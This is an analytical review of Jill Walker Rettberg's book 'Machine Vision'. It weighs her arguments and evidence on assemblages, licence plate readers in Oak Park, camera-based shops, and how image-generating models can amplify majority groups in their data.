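# Jill Walker Rettberg's "Machine Vision": its arguments, evidence and reception

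## The book and its account of how people and machines see together

*Machine Vision*, a book by Jill Walker Rettberg, is a study of how looking at the world through cameras and software affects human sight. Rettberg is professor of digital culture at the University of Bergen in Norway. Polity, a British academic press, published the 219-page book on 29 September 2023, according to Rettberg's web page for it. There is also a free open-access edition. The European Union funded the project behind the book through the European Research Council.

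The book has five chapters. The first is about seeing more, with lenses, telescopes and infrared cameras, and the second is about seeing differently from the unaided eye. The third uses a dispute over police cameras in Oak Park, a suburb of Chicago, to discuss the wish to see everything. The fourth is about the people machines look at, and the fifth is about what machines miss and how people trick them. The conclusion is titled "Hope". Rettberg argues throughout that cameras and algorithms never see alone, and that what they pick out, and whom this helps or harms, depends on the people, laws, histories and fears around them.

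### Evidence from novels, games and a household

The book came out of a research project, Machine Vision in Everyday Life, which Rettberg led from August 2018 to July 2024. Part of the work was fieldwork in places such as Taipei, Hong Kong and Chicago, according to *Seeing machine vision as more than a technology*, an article from CORDIS, the European Commission's service for research results. The larger part was a database of 500 works, which Rettberg, Kronman and colleagues (2022) describe in *Representations of machine vision technologies in artworks, games and narratives*. It contains 77 digital games, 190 artworks and 233 novels, films and other narratives. The team looked for works in which at least one of 26 technologies mattered, from facial recognition to satellite images, and read, watched and played the works themselves. Four-fifths of the works date from 2011 to 2021, and 78.6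 per cent come from North America and Europe, although the team made real efforts to find works from elsewhere, so the collection records what mostly Western artists and writers have recently imagined.

To compare a novel with a video game, the team needed a unit smaller than the whole work. *Machine vision situations* (Gunderson, Solberg and colleagues, 2024) defines that unit as the moment when a machine vision technology comes into play and affects what happens. The database holds 874 such situations. For each one, the researchers listed everyone and everything involved and assigned them verbs, ending in "-ing" for what a participant does and in "-ed" for what others do to it. In the game *Detroit: Become Human*, the android detective Connor can hack a surveillance camera in a lift and kill the two guards beside him. The entry describes Connor as "hacking", "fighting", "cloaking" and "killing".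 The camera is "hacked" and "blinded", and through it so is the corporation that owns it.

An earlier scheme sorted people into "operators" of a technology and people "watched" through it. The team dropped this scheme because it assumed that one person always uses the machine as a tool to look at another.

The researchers had expected verbs for seeing and recording, but they also found themselves listing deciding, tricking and killing. Gunderson and colleagues conclude that stories and games undermine the idea of technologies as mere tools under human control. The data don't support so strong a conclusion. The scheme deliberately puts people, devices and institutions on the same level, and the researchers choose the verbs, so they will find agency spread among all three wherever they apply it. A drone that "decides" in a short story is good evidence only of how that story portrays drones.

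In the book, Rettberg uses the works as cases for close reading and hardly counts anything. She argues that fiction is worth including because it lets people imagine how a situation would feel before they have to live in it, which computer science textbooks do not do. One example is an episode of the television series *Black Mirror* in which a mother has an implant put into her daughter. The implant lets the mother watch whatever the child sees and hides blood and other upsetting things from the child.

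The passages about Rettberg's own life have a different justification. If all knowledge comes from somewhere, a writer ought to say where, so she tells readers that she is a white woman who grew up in Australia and Norway and lived in Oak Park for the first half of 2022.

### Rules for seeing, from the hand to the camera

Rettberg defines machine vision as the registration, analysis and representation of visual information by machines and algorithms. She prefers the term to "computer vision", which engineers use, because she wants to include the centuries before computers. The oldest object in her history is a mirror from Anatolia, made about 8,000 years ago from polished obsidian, a black volcanic glass. It is a half-sphere that fits in the palm. She pictures a person seeing their own face in it as never before, while others stand around and laugh or gasp, and she compares this to the way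 we hold up a phone for a selfie.

The mirror does not strictly fit the definition, since it doesn't store or analyse anything. Rettberg includes it because of the group around it, which includes a person, an object, some onlookers and their interpretations of the reflection. She needs a later invention to make the link to algorithms.

That invention is linear perspective, a method of drawing depth on a flat surface so that parallel lines running away from the viewer meet at a vanishing point. Filippo Brunelleschi painted the first known examples in Florence in 1425. Ten years later Leon Battista Alberti wrote down the rules, telling painters to imagine the scene through a window with a grid on it. Rettberg calls this an algorithm, and the word fits because a fixed series of steps turns a solid object into a flat drawing, and someone who knows the steps can work back from the drawing to the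 object. In *Off Center Episode 14* (2025), a podcast conversation with her husband and colleague Scott Rettberg, she says one result was that builders could work from precise technical drawings instead of having to learn each new construction from another person.

Rettberg turns next to Galileo's drawings of the moon, a history she takes from the art historian Edgerton. In 1609 most people believed the moon was a perfectly smooth sphere, and the first observers to draw it through a telescope drew it smooth. Galileo had trained in perspective drawing, and the manuals of the time included exercises in shading spheres covered with raised triangles. He interpreted the dark patches as the shadows of mountains and used geometry to estimate a peak's height from the length of its shadow. Rettberg herself describes perspective as the software for the telescope's hardware. Her claim that the drawing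 exercises "must have" helped Galileo is an inference, though a likely one.

Photography built the rules of perspective into the camera, so nobody had to construct the vanishing point any more. From the 1880s, Kodak promised that customers need only press the button. Rettberg argues that as cameras spread, so did perspective and the idea that it shows the world objectively.

Rettberg writes that photography "encoded" the software of perspective in the camera, which is slightly too strong. A dark room with a small hole in one wall projects a perspective image onto the opposite wall, so the optics don't depend on anyone knowing Alberti's rules. The camera instead spread the habit of taking this kind of picture for the truth, and Rettberg's own examples show that people did not have to adopt it. Chinese photographers in the nineteenth century brushed bamboo and plum motifs onto their prints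 and added calligraphy to bring them closer to painting. Engineers today write software that alters the perspective of selfies, because a phone held close to the face makes the nose look too big.

Pictures that follow rules can also be part of an operation instead of only showing something. The filmmaker Harun Farocki introduced the term "operative image" in 2001 for images used this way, though most writers now say "operational". Rettberg's example is the passport. For a century, border officers have compared the photograph with the traveller's face. The passport system now also stores the face as data, and at an automatic gate a computer compares that data with what the gate's camera picks up. The gate then opens or stays shut without anyone looking at a picture.

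Rettberg also counts technical drawings among the first operational images, and at one point wonders whether all images might be operational, since eyes and brains process them too. If so, the term would no longer distinguish some images from others. It is most useful for cases like the passport gate, where a machine acts on visual data that no person needs to see.

### Who is in charge, the camera or the photographer?

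Rettberg starts her main argument from a 1988 essay by Donna Haraway, a theorist of science and feminism. Haraway argues that all seeing is partial because it happens in a particular body or device and from a particular place. Rettberg calls this situated vision. From her window she sees roughly what her neighbour sees from theirs, but she may also know what it means that someone hasn't put the rubbish out. A satellite image of the same street shows more roofs but doesn't include that knowledge. Haraway calls the promise of unsituated vision "the god trick of seeing everything from nowhere". Rettberg finds this trick in recent composite pictures of the Earth, which show every continent cloudless and perfectly lit. An astronaut took the famous "Blue Marble" photograph of 1972, but nobody could have taken the newer pictures, because the planet doesn't look like that from any place at any moment.

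A camera is not neutral, and technological determinists think it contributes a great deal to what people see and do. The historian Lynn White argued in 1962 that the stirrup made feudalism possible, because stirrups let soldiers fight on horseback, mounted armies won battles, and only the rich could afford to keep such armies. The philosopher Vilém Flusser made a similar argument about the camera in 1983. He thought that a camera allows a fixed set of possible photographs and that the photographer who presses the button merely realises one of them. In Rettberg's summary, the photographer has about as much say as someone throwing dice. Society's response to the pictures then helps to improve the camera. Flusser called the photographer a functionary of this program, and Rettberg admits that taking photographs sometimes feels that way.

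Social constructivists say the reverse, that people and societies make technologies and determine what becomes of them. Rettberg objects that both camps divide the world into an active subject and a passive object, and disagree only about which is which. She thinks neither can explain why one technology has such different effects in different places. Surveillance cameras, for example, are used for one purpose in an Amazon shop in Chicago and another in a small Norwegian town. A constructivist could fairly reply that differences between societies are exactly what constructivists study. They would find it harder to explain a device that changes its users in ways nobody chose.

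Rettberg's replacement is the assemblage, a term that the philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari popularized in 1980 but never quite defined. She uses it to mean a shifting group of people, machines, laws, places and feelings that act together, so that no single member controls the result. Agency, the power to make something happen, belongs to the group, and a member may act differently in different groups. She rejects Manuel DeLanda's more systematic version as "too rigid" for her needs.

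Flusser's view is closer to Rettberg's than she allows. In a review of the book, Johanna Drucker takes his loop of human feedback and camera improvement as a dramatic demonstration of Rettberg's own idea. Drucker has a point, since the photographer, the public and the camera all shape the next camera in that loop. Rettberg does reject Flusser's conclusion that the camera prevails over people.

Her best historical illustration is the Kinoks, a group of Soviet filmmakers of the 1920s made up of the director Dziga Vertov, the editor Elizaveta Svilova and the cameraman Mikhail Kaufman. In a manifesto that Rettberg dates to 1924, they complained that filmmakers had enslaved the camera by making it copy the human eye, and they proposed to free it. Part of the text is in the camera's voice: "I, a machine, show you the world as only I can see it". Rettberg traces the manifesto's pronouns from an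 "I" that is clearly a person, to the "we" of the filmmakers, to an "I" that could be either human or machine, and finally to the "I" of the camera.

The manifesto appears to keep the old division between human and machine, with the machine now the hero and the weak human eye the obstacle. The films support Rettberg's argument better. *Kino-Pravda No. 19*, a newsreel from the same year, ends with Svilova at her editing table, choosing negatives for the film the audience is watching. Then her face appears in negative, a view no human eye could have. In *Man with a Movie Camera* (1929), a typist's face merges with a keyboard, and an eye looks out of a camera lens. Rettberg concludes that the Kinoks' "kino-eye" included the film stock, the projector, the audience and Svilova with her scissors and glue, as well as the camera. Her reading goes against the manifesto's stated programme, and she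 concedes that the blurring of voices may be unintentional, but the films support her interpretation.

### Alfred and the hat

Rettberg's most fully developed example is her family's robot vacuum cleaner, Alfred. She calls it "he" and admits to thinking of it as a pet, something like a turtle. Alfred has a collision sensor, optical sensors, a camera and lidar, which measures distance by timing the reflection of laser light. It uses these measurements to map the living room. When it meets an object that is not on the map, it takes a photograph, sends it to the family's phones and steers around the object. One photograph showed Scott Rettberg's favourite hat under the sofa. He says in the podcast that it had been missing for about six months.

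Rettberg draws on the literary theorist N. Katherine Hayles to answer whether Alfred found the hat. Hayles defines cognition as taking in information and interpreting it in a context that gives it meaning. This does not require consciousness, and people do it too when they shiver in the cold or turn towards a movement before thinking about it. Rettberg calls the machine's version technical cognition. Alfred's context is its software and its map, and meaning for Alfred is whether something is floor to clean or a trap to avoid.

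She also uses the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term *Umwelt*, the world as a given animal can sense it. An earthworm cannot see, but may know the shape of its surroundings by the feel of its body against the soil. Alfred's *Umwelt* includes obstacles but not hats. In the philosopher Charles Peirce's terms, the sign is an obstacle missing from the map, the interpretation is the photograph and the detour, and the object is the hat. Nothing in Alfred's *Umwelt* indicates that a hat goes on a head, or that somebody wanted this one back. The lost hat was found only when a person looked at a phone and recognised it.

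Specialists in biosemiotics, the study of how living things interpret signs, long refused to describe computers in these terms because computers, unlike organisms, do not maintain themselves. Hayles replies that a computer with sensors has to cope with accidents and ambiguous data much as organisms do. That is enough to justify "cognition" in her thin sense, but it leaves out that Alfred, the vacuum cleaner, has no stake in a clean floor. Scott Rettberg remarks in the podcast that someone could easily program the machine to recognise a hat, so Alfred's failure to do so does not prove a limit on machines in general.

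Rettberg extends the idea of the *Umwelt* to systems that learn from data. When the pandemic led people to buy masks and toilet paper, the algorithms that companies such as Amazon used to plan their stock stopped working well. They had learned from ordinary shopping, so their *Umwelt* included nothing that corresponded to people's fear.

Rettberg describes Alfred as sharing its agency with the family, who empty the dust and untangle the cables, and with the floors, the furniture, the dust, the electric current and the app on the phones. She does not list the company that built a machine to take photographs inside people's homes. Yet when she describes making a TikTok video with a face filter, she suggests including the company that owns TikTok, the workers who mined the minerals for the phone, and perhaps the law.

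### Where an assemblage stops

Rettberg is also loose elsewhere about what belongs to an assemblage. She grants that an expressway has no cognition, but still counts the Kennedy Expressway in Chicago as part of the local surveillance assemblage. Heavy camera coverage there sends would-be criminals elsewhere, and the road's design lets drivers speed off it into quiet residential streets. She also includes fear and gives it a leading role. With a road and a feeling both included, it is fair to ask what she would exclude.

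Gunderson and colleagues decide what belongs in an assemblage using a test from the sociologist Bruno Latour, by which a thing has agency if it makes a difference to what some other agent does. The test excludes a thing if nobody would act differently without it, but it sets no limit on how many connections to follow. In the entry for *Detroit: Become Human* the team left out the player, the console and the company that made the game, and they remark that "one could follow these connections forever". They draw the boundary to suit the purpose of the research. This is reasonable, since most explanations are selective in the same way. A fire investigator's report, for example, names the cigarette and leaves out the oxygen. But two researchers can then draw different assemblages around the same camera, and the concept gives them no way to determine who has left out something important.

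Describing people and machines as an assemblage also doesn't show how much each member matters. Gunderson and colleagues stress that shared agency need not be equal. In their reading of a story by Annalee Newitz about military drones, the corporation is "ordering" and the drones are "obeying". But they begin their paper with a wrongful arrest after a facial recognition error, and ask whether the police, the algorithm or its programmers are responsible. Tracing the assemblage identifies more candidates but doesn't settle how to divide the blame among them.

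According to its grant record on CORDIS, the project was meant to produce "a cohesive theory of everyday machine vision". Rettberg's concept is more modest, a way of looking that she values for the ideas it generates. It does not predict what will happen when a town passes a privacy law or is frightened by a shooting, but it does imply that the same device will not have the same effects everywhere. In *What Machine Vision Does*, the project's final report, Rettberg, Gunderson and colleagues find this hopeful, because people can change the technology by changing its context.

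The forecast could turn out false, but few people would expect it to. Where two countries differ, something simpler than an assemblage may explain the difference. Private smart surveillance has spread across the United States but is mostly illegal in Norway, and that explains much of the difference without reference to trust or fear. Rettberg maintains that the cameras would work differently in Bergen even if the law allowed them. She may well be right, but testing this would require comparing towns that have the same laws and differ in how much people trust their neighbours.

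## Surveillance cameras in Oak Park, Norwegian shops and Amazon stores

The dispute in Oak Park is the book's main test of the idea that a camera's effects depend on what surrounds it. Soon after Rettberg and her family moved there in early 2022, the town began to argue about automated licence plate readers, cameras that read and store the plate of every passing car and can alert the police.

### Twenty cameras, then eight

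The argument began with a shooting just after midnight on 7 November 2021, when people in two cars fired at each other as they drove down a residential street. Three households later found bullet casings in their walls. A neighbour's Ring doorbell, an Amazon product with a built-in camera, recorded the shots and the passing cars, and a local news site published the video. Neighbours who wanted safer streets proposed speed bumps and cul-de-sacs, but these would have needed a long approval process, whereas the United States hardly regulates surveillance cameras. A few months later, the police asked the village board for twenty licence plate readers from the company Flock Safety.

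The Village of Oak Park's *Automated License Plate Readers* (2022), a web page for residents, explains that a camera photographs a plate and software compares the number with police lists of stolen cars and other wanted vehicles. If the number is on a list, an officer gets an alert and has to check that it is accurate and still current. Police can also search the stored records, which Flock deletes after 30 days by default. Rettberg adds that a Flock camera cost about $2,500 in 2022, whereas a fixed reader could cost up to $100,000 a decade earlier. The lower price meant Flock could sell to neighbourhood associations as well as to the police.

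In April 2022 the board rejected the twenty cameras by four votes to three and then approved eight by the same margin, according to the Wednesday Journal, the local weekly newspaper. The village president, Vicki Scaman, cast the deciding vote both times. She made the purchase conditional on a privacy policy and on monthly reviews by a citizens' committee that oversees the police. One trustee who voted no warned of a "virtual sundown town", a reference to the American towns that once forced Black people to leave by nightfall.

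Opponents also reminded the board of a Black family in Colorado whom police had stopped after a plate reader wrongly matched their car to a stolen one. Officers pulled the family out at gunpoint, and four children lay face down on the asphalt, the two oldest with their hands cuffed behind their backs. Rettberg attributes the match to Flock's system and notes that the officers were following local guidelines, which treated every stop of a stolen vehicle as high-risk.

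Rettberg thinks the town's history explains why it debated cameras that most towns buy without discussion. Until the 1950s almost everyone in Oak Park was white. When the chemist Percy Julian and the sociologist Anna Johnson Julian, a Black couple, moved there in 1951, attackers firebombed their house twice. Other residents fought back and set up a Community Relations Commission in 1963. The village passed a fair housing law in 1968, and a housing centre began steering Black and white tenants towards buildings where they would mix. Next-door Austin, which is part of Chicago, lost its white residents and then much of its Black middle class. In Austin 39 per cent of households earn less than $25,000 a year, while 48 per cent of those in Oak Park earn more than $100,000. A local campaign group calculated in 2020 that Oak Park's police stopped Black people on the street six times as often as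 white people. In 2022 the commission set up in 1963 wrote to the board to oppose the cameras.

Rettberg had her own reason to be afraid, because during the debate two young men knocked her husband down on a railway platform and broke his arm. She wrote the first draft of the chapter "as a kind of therapy" and chose to leave some of her feelings in. Cameras recorded the assault but did not stop it, and the same men attacked three other people at the station within about an hour and a half. But the footage identified them and served as evidence when they were imprisoned.

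### The wish for a guardian

Rettberg connects the cameras to a much older wish for someone who sees everything and protects the good. Her examples include Argus, the giant with a hundred eyes who served the goddess Hera, and a painting by Hieronymus Bosch in the shape of an eye, with Christ in the pupil and a warning that God sees. The American military has named aerial surveillance systems ARGUS and Gorgon Stare. Flock's advertising is gentler, with brightly coloured photographs of children, cameras called Sparrow and Falcon, and a promise to cut crime "by up to 70%". Flock also repeatedly uses the word "objective", as did Oak Park's village manager when he presented the system.

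Rettberg sees this as Haraway's god trick and as an example of what the media scholar José van Dijck calls dataism, the belief that all kinds of human behaviour can be objectively measured and tracked. She argues that people who have stopped trusting each other put their faith in machines, much as people once put it in God.

That describes Flock's advertising better than it describes Oak Park's decision. The village manager told the board that the readers would help investigate crimes and were not meant to prevent them. Eight cameras covered only about 6 per cent of the roughly 130 places where a car can enter the town. A person can want the police to find a gunman's car without expecting cameras to watch over the whole town.

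### A loop of fear and cameras

Rettberg explains the spread of home and street cameras in the United States as a loop. Frightened people buy cameras, the cameras record frightening events, and the owners share the videos. Neighbours who watch them become more afraid and less trusting, and want more cameras.

She bases the start of the loop on what she saw in Oak Park, which asked for plate readers because of a shooting. She guesses that a fifth of the houses she walked past there had Ring doorbells. She also cites the east side of Charleston, South Carolina, where a mostly Black church raised money for 125 Ring doorbells in response to a rise in shootings. Fear led to cameras there too, but the residents chose them, whereas the groups campaigning for racial equality in Oak Park were the most sceptical.

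Rettberg's evidence on the sharing of videos comes from Neighbors by Ring, an app on which people post clips and news of local crime. The first video she saw on it showed a man with what may have been a gun taking a family's car. She noticed only days later that it had happened several miles away. She quotes the comment "This is why we need cameras on every block", which would take the loop back to its start. She explains in an endnote that she made up the quoted comments as composites of real ones to protect people's privacy, so they illustrate the mood on the app, but nobody can count or check them.

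The step from watching to fear has the most research behind it. Rettberg cites decades of studies that found people who see more crime news are more afraid, and that television has a stronger effect than print. In nearly all of Gallup's yearly surveys, most Americans say crime has risen, though it has fallen over the past half-century. These studies are about news, however, and a doorbell clip from the next street could be more or less frightening than a news report. Rettberg asks "Do doorbell videos cause fear?" but has no study of doorbells that answers the question. The same research suggests that crime news frightens people less if they live in walkable areas and often talk to their neighbors. Oak Park has friendly streets and block parties, so its residents should have been less prone to this fear.

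Rettberg's evidence is weakest for the link between distrust and support for cameras. She relies on an American survey by Molina and Sundar, who found that people with little trust in others were more positive about AI that moderates online content. But a person could easily want software to remove posts and still object to it recording everyone who drives past. Rettberg also writes that Americans' trust in one another is "well below the global average", though in her own endnote she puts it "around" the average. The figures there show that about 40 per cent of Americans and over 70 per cent of Norwegians say most people can be trusted, so the contrast with Norway holds either way.

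The loop is a reasonable guess, but researchers have studied its parts only separately, if at all. Testing it would require following the same people from when they first watch a frightening video to when they next vote on cameras.

### Do cameras reduce crime?

Rettberg's main evidence on crime is a review by the criminologist Eric Piza and colleagues of 76 studies of ordinary video surveillance, covering forty years up to 2017. Where there were cameras, vehicle and property crime fell by around 14 per cent and drug crime by 26 per cent. Violent crime and disorder did not change significantly. Crime fell only in certain kinds of place, and only when the cameras were combined with other measures, such as more police patrols or better lighting. The US studies showed no reduction in any type of crime, and Piza and colleagues suggest that American cities may have combined cameras with other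 measures less often.

In her conclusion, Rettberg writes that "there is no evidence that more surveillance reduces crime", but the review she relies on provides evidence that it sometimes does. As she points out, the review included no automated systems. She adds that instant alerts might help the police respond, if there are enough officers to send.

Because research on automated cameras is scarce, Rettberg turns to ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that alerts the police to sounds like gunfire. The MacArthur Justice Center, a legal group that has sued the Chicago police over the system, calculated in 2021 that 86 per cent of the city's ShotSpotter deployments turned up no crime, or more than sixty a day. The city's inspector general reported similar figures and found officers stopping and searching people merely because they were in places with frequent alerts. A national comparison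 of places with and without ShotSpotter from 1999 to 2016 showed no significant effect on gun killings or arrests. In a partly randomised trial elsewhere in 2018, reports of gunfire more than doubled but confirmed shootings did not rise significantly.

Some of the 86 per cent may have been real shots that left no victim or casing, so the rate of false alarms may be lower. The national comparison and the trial are stronger evidence that the system did little good. But both concern gunshot detection, while plate readers are supposed to help find out who drove away. Oak Park's officials said they wanted plate readers for criminal investigations. Koper and Lum studied what the readers contribute to such investigations, but Rettberg cites the study in her notes only for the price of the cameras.

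The platform cameras in her husband's case did not deter the crime, but they did provide useful evidence. Comparing the number of crimes before and after the cameras were installed would not have shown this benefit.

### What the eight readers did

Oak Park's license plate readers scanned over five million plates in their first 21 months, which led to 37 stops, according to *May 2024 Flock Analysis* (Barnhart, 2024). The chair of the oversight committee wrote this memo for the majority that wanted to end the contract. In 32 of the stops, the police were looking for a stolen car, and in 15 of those the car should no longer have been on the list. Everyone stopped by mistake was Black, except for one person whose race the police did not report.

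Barnhart attributes all 15 errors to a regional police database that nobody had updated after the cars were recovered, so a sharper camera would not have prevented any of them. Officers were supposed to check that each alert was current, but that is hard to do when the official record is out of date. In her chapter, Rettberg presents the danger mostly as machines misidentifying people and cars. The Oak Park police could stop the wrong driver even when the camera had read the plate correctly, which supports her general argument better than the chapter does.

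Three of the seven members of the Oak Park Citizens Police Oversight Committee disagreed in the *Memo of Dissent to CPOC Flock Vote* (2024). They pointed out that the readers don't record race, and that in the first ten months police had made 12 arrests and confiscated three guns through the stops. They wrote that only 12 people had been stopped because of old data, out of some three million scanned plates, and that some of them might have been glad the police were looking for their car. Measured against three million scans, an average driver's risk of a mistaken stop was tiny. But how far an officer should trust an alert depends on how often the resulting stops are mistakes, and nearly half the stops for stolen cars were. It is harder to tell from 15 cases why the mistakes fell on Black drivers, without knowing whose cars thieves take and who drives past the cameras.

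Many alerts led to no police action. In April 2024, the system produced alerts for 140 stolen cars, 15 vehicles linked to felonies and 13 missing people, but the police reported no stops. They blamed a shortage of officers, and the dissenting members said the force had about 81 people when it should have had 118. These results are consistent with Piza's review, in which cameras helped only when people took further action.

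It is unclear whether the readers helped detectives. In the second half of 2024 the police searched the data in connection with 48 incidents, and two stops led to four arrests. But the Wednesday Journal (2025) reported that the department would not tell the committee what came of the searches, and the committee concluded that there was "no evidence whatsoever" that the readers had played a meaningful role in any investigation. The missing results don't prove that the searches failed, but a department that wanted to keep its cameras had good reason to publish any successes.

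The committee's request also weakens one of Rettberg's examples of dataism. Chicago's inspector general suggested that better records might yet show ShotSpotter to be effective, which Rettberg takes as a sign of how strongly people believe in data. But Oak Park's sceptics asked for much the same kind of records because they doubted the cameras.

### Searches from outside the town

In 2022 the Village of Oak Park assured residents that Flock and its clients did not work with federal agencies on immigration enforcement. From January 2024 an Illinois law also restricted the sharing of licence-plate data for immigration enforcement and abortion investigations. The board renewed the contract in June 2024, again by four votes to three (Wednesday Journal, 2024). The committee members who favoured renewal had described the misuse of data by other states as "a hypothetical situation with few chances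 of happening".

A year later the police chief, Shatonya Johnson, told the trustees that police in Palos Heights, another Chicago suburb, had made 28 statewide searches in January that included Oak Park's data, and had given an immigration violation as the reason. Illinois officials said that 46 agencies around the country had searched the state's data illegally. One search under investigation was by Texas police looking for a woman they believed had had an abortion. Flock replied that this was a lawful search for a missing person, and that the company had cut off 47 agencies. The Wednesday Journal (2025) reported that Oak Park's board voted on 5 August 2025 to cancel the contract, and that the cameras stopped recording the next evening.

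A trustee who voted with the 5–2 majority gave his reasons in the Wednesday Journal (2025), including that users could look up a car's past locations without a warrant. Others cited immigration enforcement and their distrust of Flock. The two who voted against wanted to switch the cameras off for 90 days and consult the police first. One of them, Cory Wesley, agreed that the danger was real and said he had not foreseen it "last year under the Biden administration".

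His remark is some of the best evidence for Rettberg's view that a camera's effects depend on its setting. The town, the eight cameras and the state law were the same as the year before, but a different federal government had made the stored data more dangerous to some of the people driving past. The case also goes against her account of distrust. Although distrust of strangers may sell surveillance, distrust of the seller or the government can lead people to get rid of cameras, as it did here.

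The episode also shows how little control a town has over its own camera settings. Oak Park let its police use the cameras only for a few serious crimes, but a department elsewhere used the data for something the village forbade. The Daily Herald's *Mount Prospect renews contract with controversial license plate camera reader outfit* reports that Mount Prospect and about 80 other Illinois agencies had opened their cameras to the whole country by clicking on a setting they misunderstood. According to the Berkeley Police Accountability Board (2026), police in Mountain View, California, discovered that Flock had turned on nationwide access without telling them, which let in federal agencies including the Air Force.

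Mount Prospect renewed its contract anyway, for two years. Several more Chicago suburbs renewed theirs in August 2026, according to CBS News' *Will County renews agreements with several suburbs for controversial Flock cameras*. By November 2026, Evanston, Berwyn and Homer Glen had joined Oak Park in ending or pausing their use of plate readers, and campaigners in Warrenville were collecting signatures for an advisory vote (Miller 2026, *Flock coverage roundup*). All these suburbs are under the same state law, so it cannot explain their different choices. Local politics, crime and trust might, but separating their effects would require a study of the towns.

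### An island shop and an Amazon store

Rettberg compares two kinds of grocery shop more directly. Tansøy, an island off Norway's west coast, has fewer than 100 inhabitants. Since June 2022 they have been able to use its only grocery shop all day without staff present. They open the door with a bank card, scan their own shopping, and can call the owner if they wish. The owner watches the cameras through an app and now has time to go fishing.

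The Amazon Fresh store near Oak Park had hundreds of cameras hanging from the ceiling and software that recorded what each customer took from the shelves. The store also had plenty of staff. Rettberg scanned an app to get in, noticed that the bananas were spaced apart so that the cameras could count them, and tried to confuse the system by putting things back. Her receipt arrived an hour later with one mistake.

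Rettberg argues that the cameras on Tansøy add to trust between neighbours, while Amazon's serve a company that wants to know everything about its customers. But the shops differ in almost every way, including the technology: the Tansøy shop has ordinary cameras and a self-checkout, while Amazon uses image recognition linked to a customer's account. The comparison therefore cannot show what Amazon's system would do on Tansøy. It also doesn't separate the effect of trust from that of surveillance, because the island's shopkeeper credits both. He says customers behave well when you trust them, and then mentions his "lots of cameras". Rettberg searched the Norwegian press for thefts from unstaffed shops and found only a farmer who was losing about three trays of eggs a week from a roadside fridge. Small thefts seldom make the news, so the lack of reports is weak evidence of honesty.

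Rettberg's brief discussion of libraries is a better test of how much the country matters, because the technology is roughly the same in both places. Many Norwegian libraries let registered members stay after the staff go home, with cameras and an occasional visit from a guard. A few American libraries in small towns do the same. In American cities, Rettberg writes, libraries often double as shelters for homeless people. Town size and poverty appear to matter more than the country.

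She also speculates that collecting data on customers' faces and movements may have been the main purpose of the Amazon stores. Later events count against this. In January 2026 Amazon announced that it was closing its Fresh and Go stores, which it would have had a reason to keep open if it valued them chiefly for their data. Wahba (2026), in *Amazon is closing its futuristic Go and Fresh stores*, treats the closures as proof that technology and logistics are not enough to make a shop succeed. However, Amazon said it would keep using and expanding the stores' camera-based checkout-free technology, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Seattle-based Amazon to close Amazon Go, Amazon Fresh stores, shift focus*.

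### A military camera in an artist's hands

Rettberg's example of the artist Richard Mosse shows what changes when the same device is used in a different setting. Between 2014 and 2017, Mosse filmed refugees on their way into Europe and in camps there, using thermal cameras that can pick out a person 30 kilometres away. Armies and border guards use these cameras to find people in the dark, and civilians can't normally get them. In *Incoming*, Mosse films a man cooling his face with water on a hot day, and people whom rescuers have pulled from the sea. The cold bodies look white, with dark handprints where volunteers have tried to rub them warm.

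Mosse used thermal cameras to draw attention to people whom border guards use them to keep out. The purpose changed with the setting, but the images changed much less. The cameras register heat instead of visible light, which makes faces hard to recognise whoever is filming. Rettberg accepts that this keeps some of the distance the military designed into them. An artist still cannot use them to make an ordinary portrait from which a viewer could later recognise the person.

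## Faces, normality and generated images

Most of the software in Rettberg's fourth chapter is designed to analyse faces, unlike Mosse's thermal cameras. She calls the way machine vision looks at and sorts people "the algorithmic gaze". The phrase adapts the "male gaze" of the film theorist Laura Mulvey, who argued in the 1970s that mainstream cinema shows women as a male voyeur would see them. Rettberg attributes the male gaze to the combination of cameras, a patriarchal society and big-budget Hollywood, rather than to cameras alone, because the Kinoks used similar equipment in the early Soviet Union to make a different kind of film.

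Rettberg's main claim about the algorithmic gaze is that machine learning "has a normalising effect". She argues that a trained model favours what is most common in its data and treats the rest as deviation. The claim depends on how such models learn, and she makes two mistakes when explaining this process in the book's introduction.

### How a model learns from pictures

Rettberg's example is a program that learns to recognise cats. People label photographs "cat" or "not cat". The program combines the numbers that make up each photograph with adjustable numbers called parameters, which start out random, to produce a score. If a cat should score 1 and the program gives it 0.6, the parameters need to change. Training calculates whether raising each parameter slightly would increase or reduce the error, then moves all of them a little in the direction that reduces it. Rettberg instead writes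 that the program changes its processes "more or less at random" and learns from what works, which would be hopelessly slow with millions of parameters. Chance does affect the starting values and usually the order of the photographs.

The correction helps her argument because common kinds of picture contribute most to the total error. Training therefore improves the model mainly on those kinds, and the model can do badly on rare kinds without adding much to the total.

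A trained model represents a picture or a word as a vector, a list of numbers that gives its position in a space with many dimensions. In a model trained on captioned pictures, photographs of cats lie close to one another and to the word "cat". OpenAI's model CLIP has a single unit that responds to drawings of spiders, the written word "spider" and Spider-Man. A model's parameters are the settings that turn a picture into a vector, and there are usually far more of them than there are numbers in the vector. Rettberg instead says a vector has one number for each parameter, which would put a cat in a space of a billion dimensions. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) trained a face generator with about 62 million parameters, but each picture it makes consists of 12,288 numbers, three colour values for each of 64 by 64 points.

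Most recent image generators are diffusion models. During training, a program adds noise to captioned pictures and the model learns to predict the noise. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by the user's description.

### From 80 per cent to 95

Rettberg illustrates normalisation with invented figures. If 80 per cent of the people in a dataset are white, she writes, a model trained on it may generate pictures in which 95 per cent are white. Learning from data does not make this increase inevitable. A model that sampled faithfully from the dataset would keep the proportion at 80 per cent, while one that always chose the most common group would produce only white people.

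To land between the two, a generator has to exaggerate the majority's share of its data. If it squared the odds, white people, who outnumber others by 4 to 1 in the data, would outnumber them by 16 to 1 in the pictures and make up about 94 per cent of the people shown. This is only an illustration, but real generators have a setting called guidance that works in a similar way. At each step the model predicts the noise twice, once with the user's description and once without it, and the program exaggerates the difference. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022), which introduced this version of the method, presents it as a way to trade variety for fidelity, and says that users of such methods must ask whether the loss of variety is acceptable.

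*Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (2026) gives an approximate formula for the result. The probability of a picture is proportional to

p(picture) × p(description | picture)^β

where a larger β means stronger guidance. Only the second factor, how well the description fits the picture, gets the extra power. Guidance would therefore square the odds in one case and leave them alone in another. Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of white and other people, but 80 per cent of those with the caption "doctor" are white. With β at 2, about 94 per cent of the generated doctors would be white. If 80 per cent of everyone in the dataset is white and the caption "a person" fits them all equally well, the share should stay at 80 per cent.

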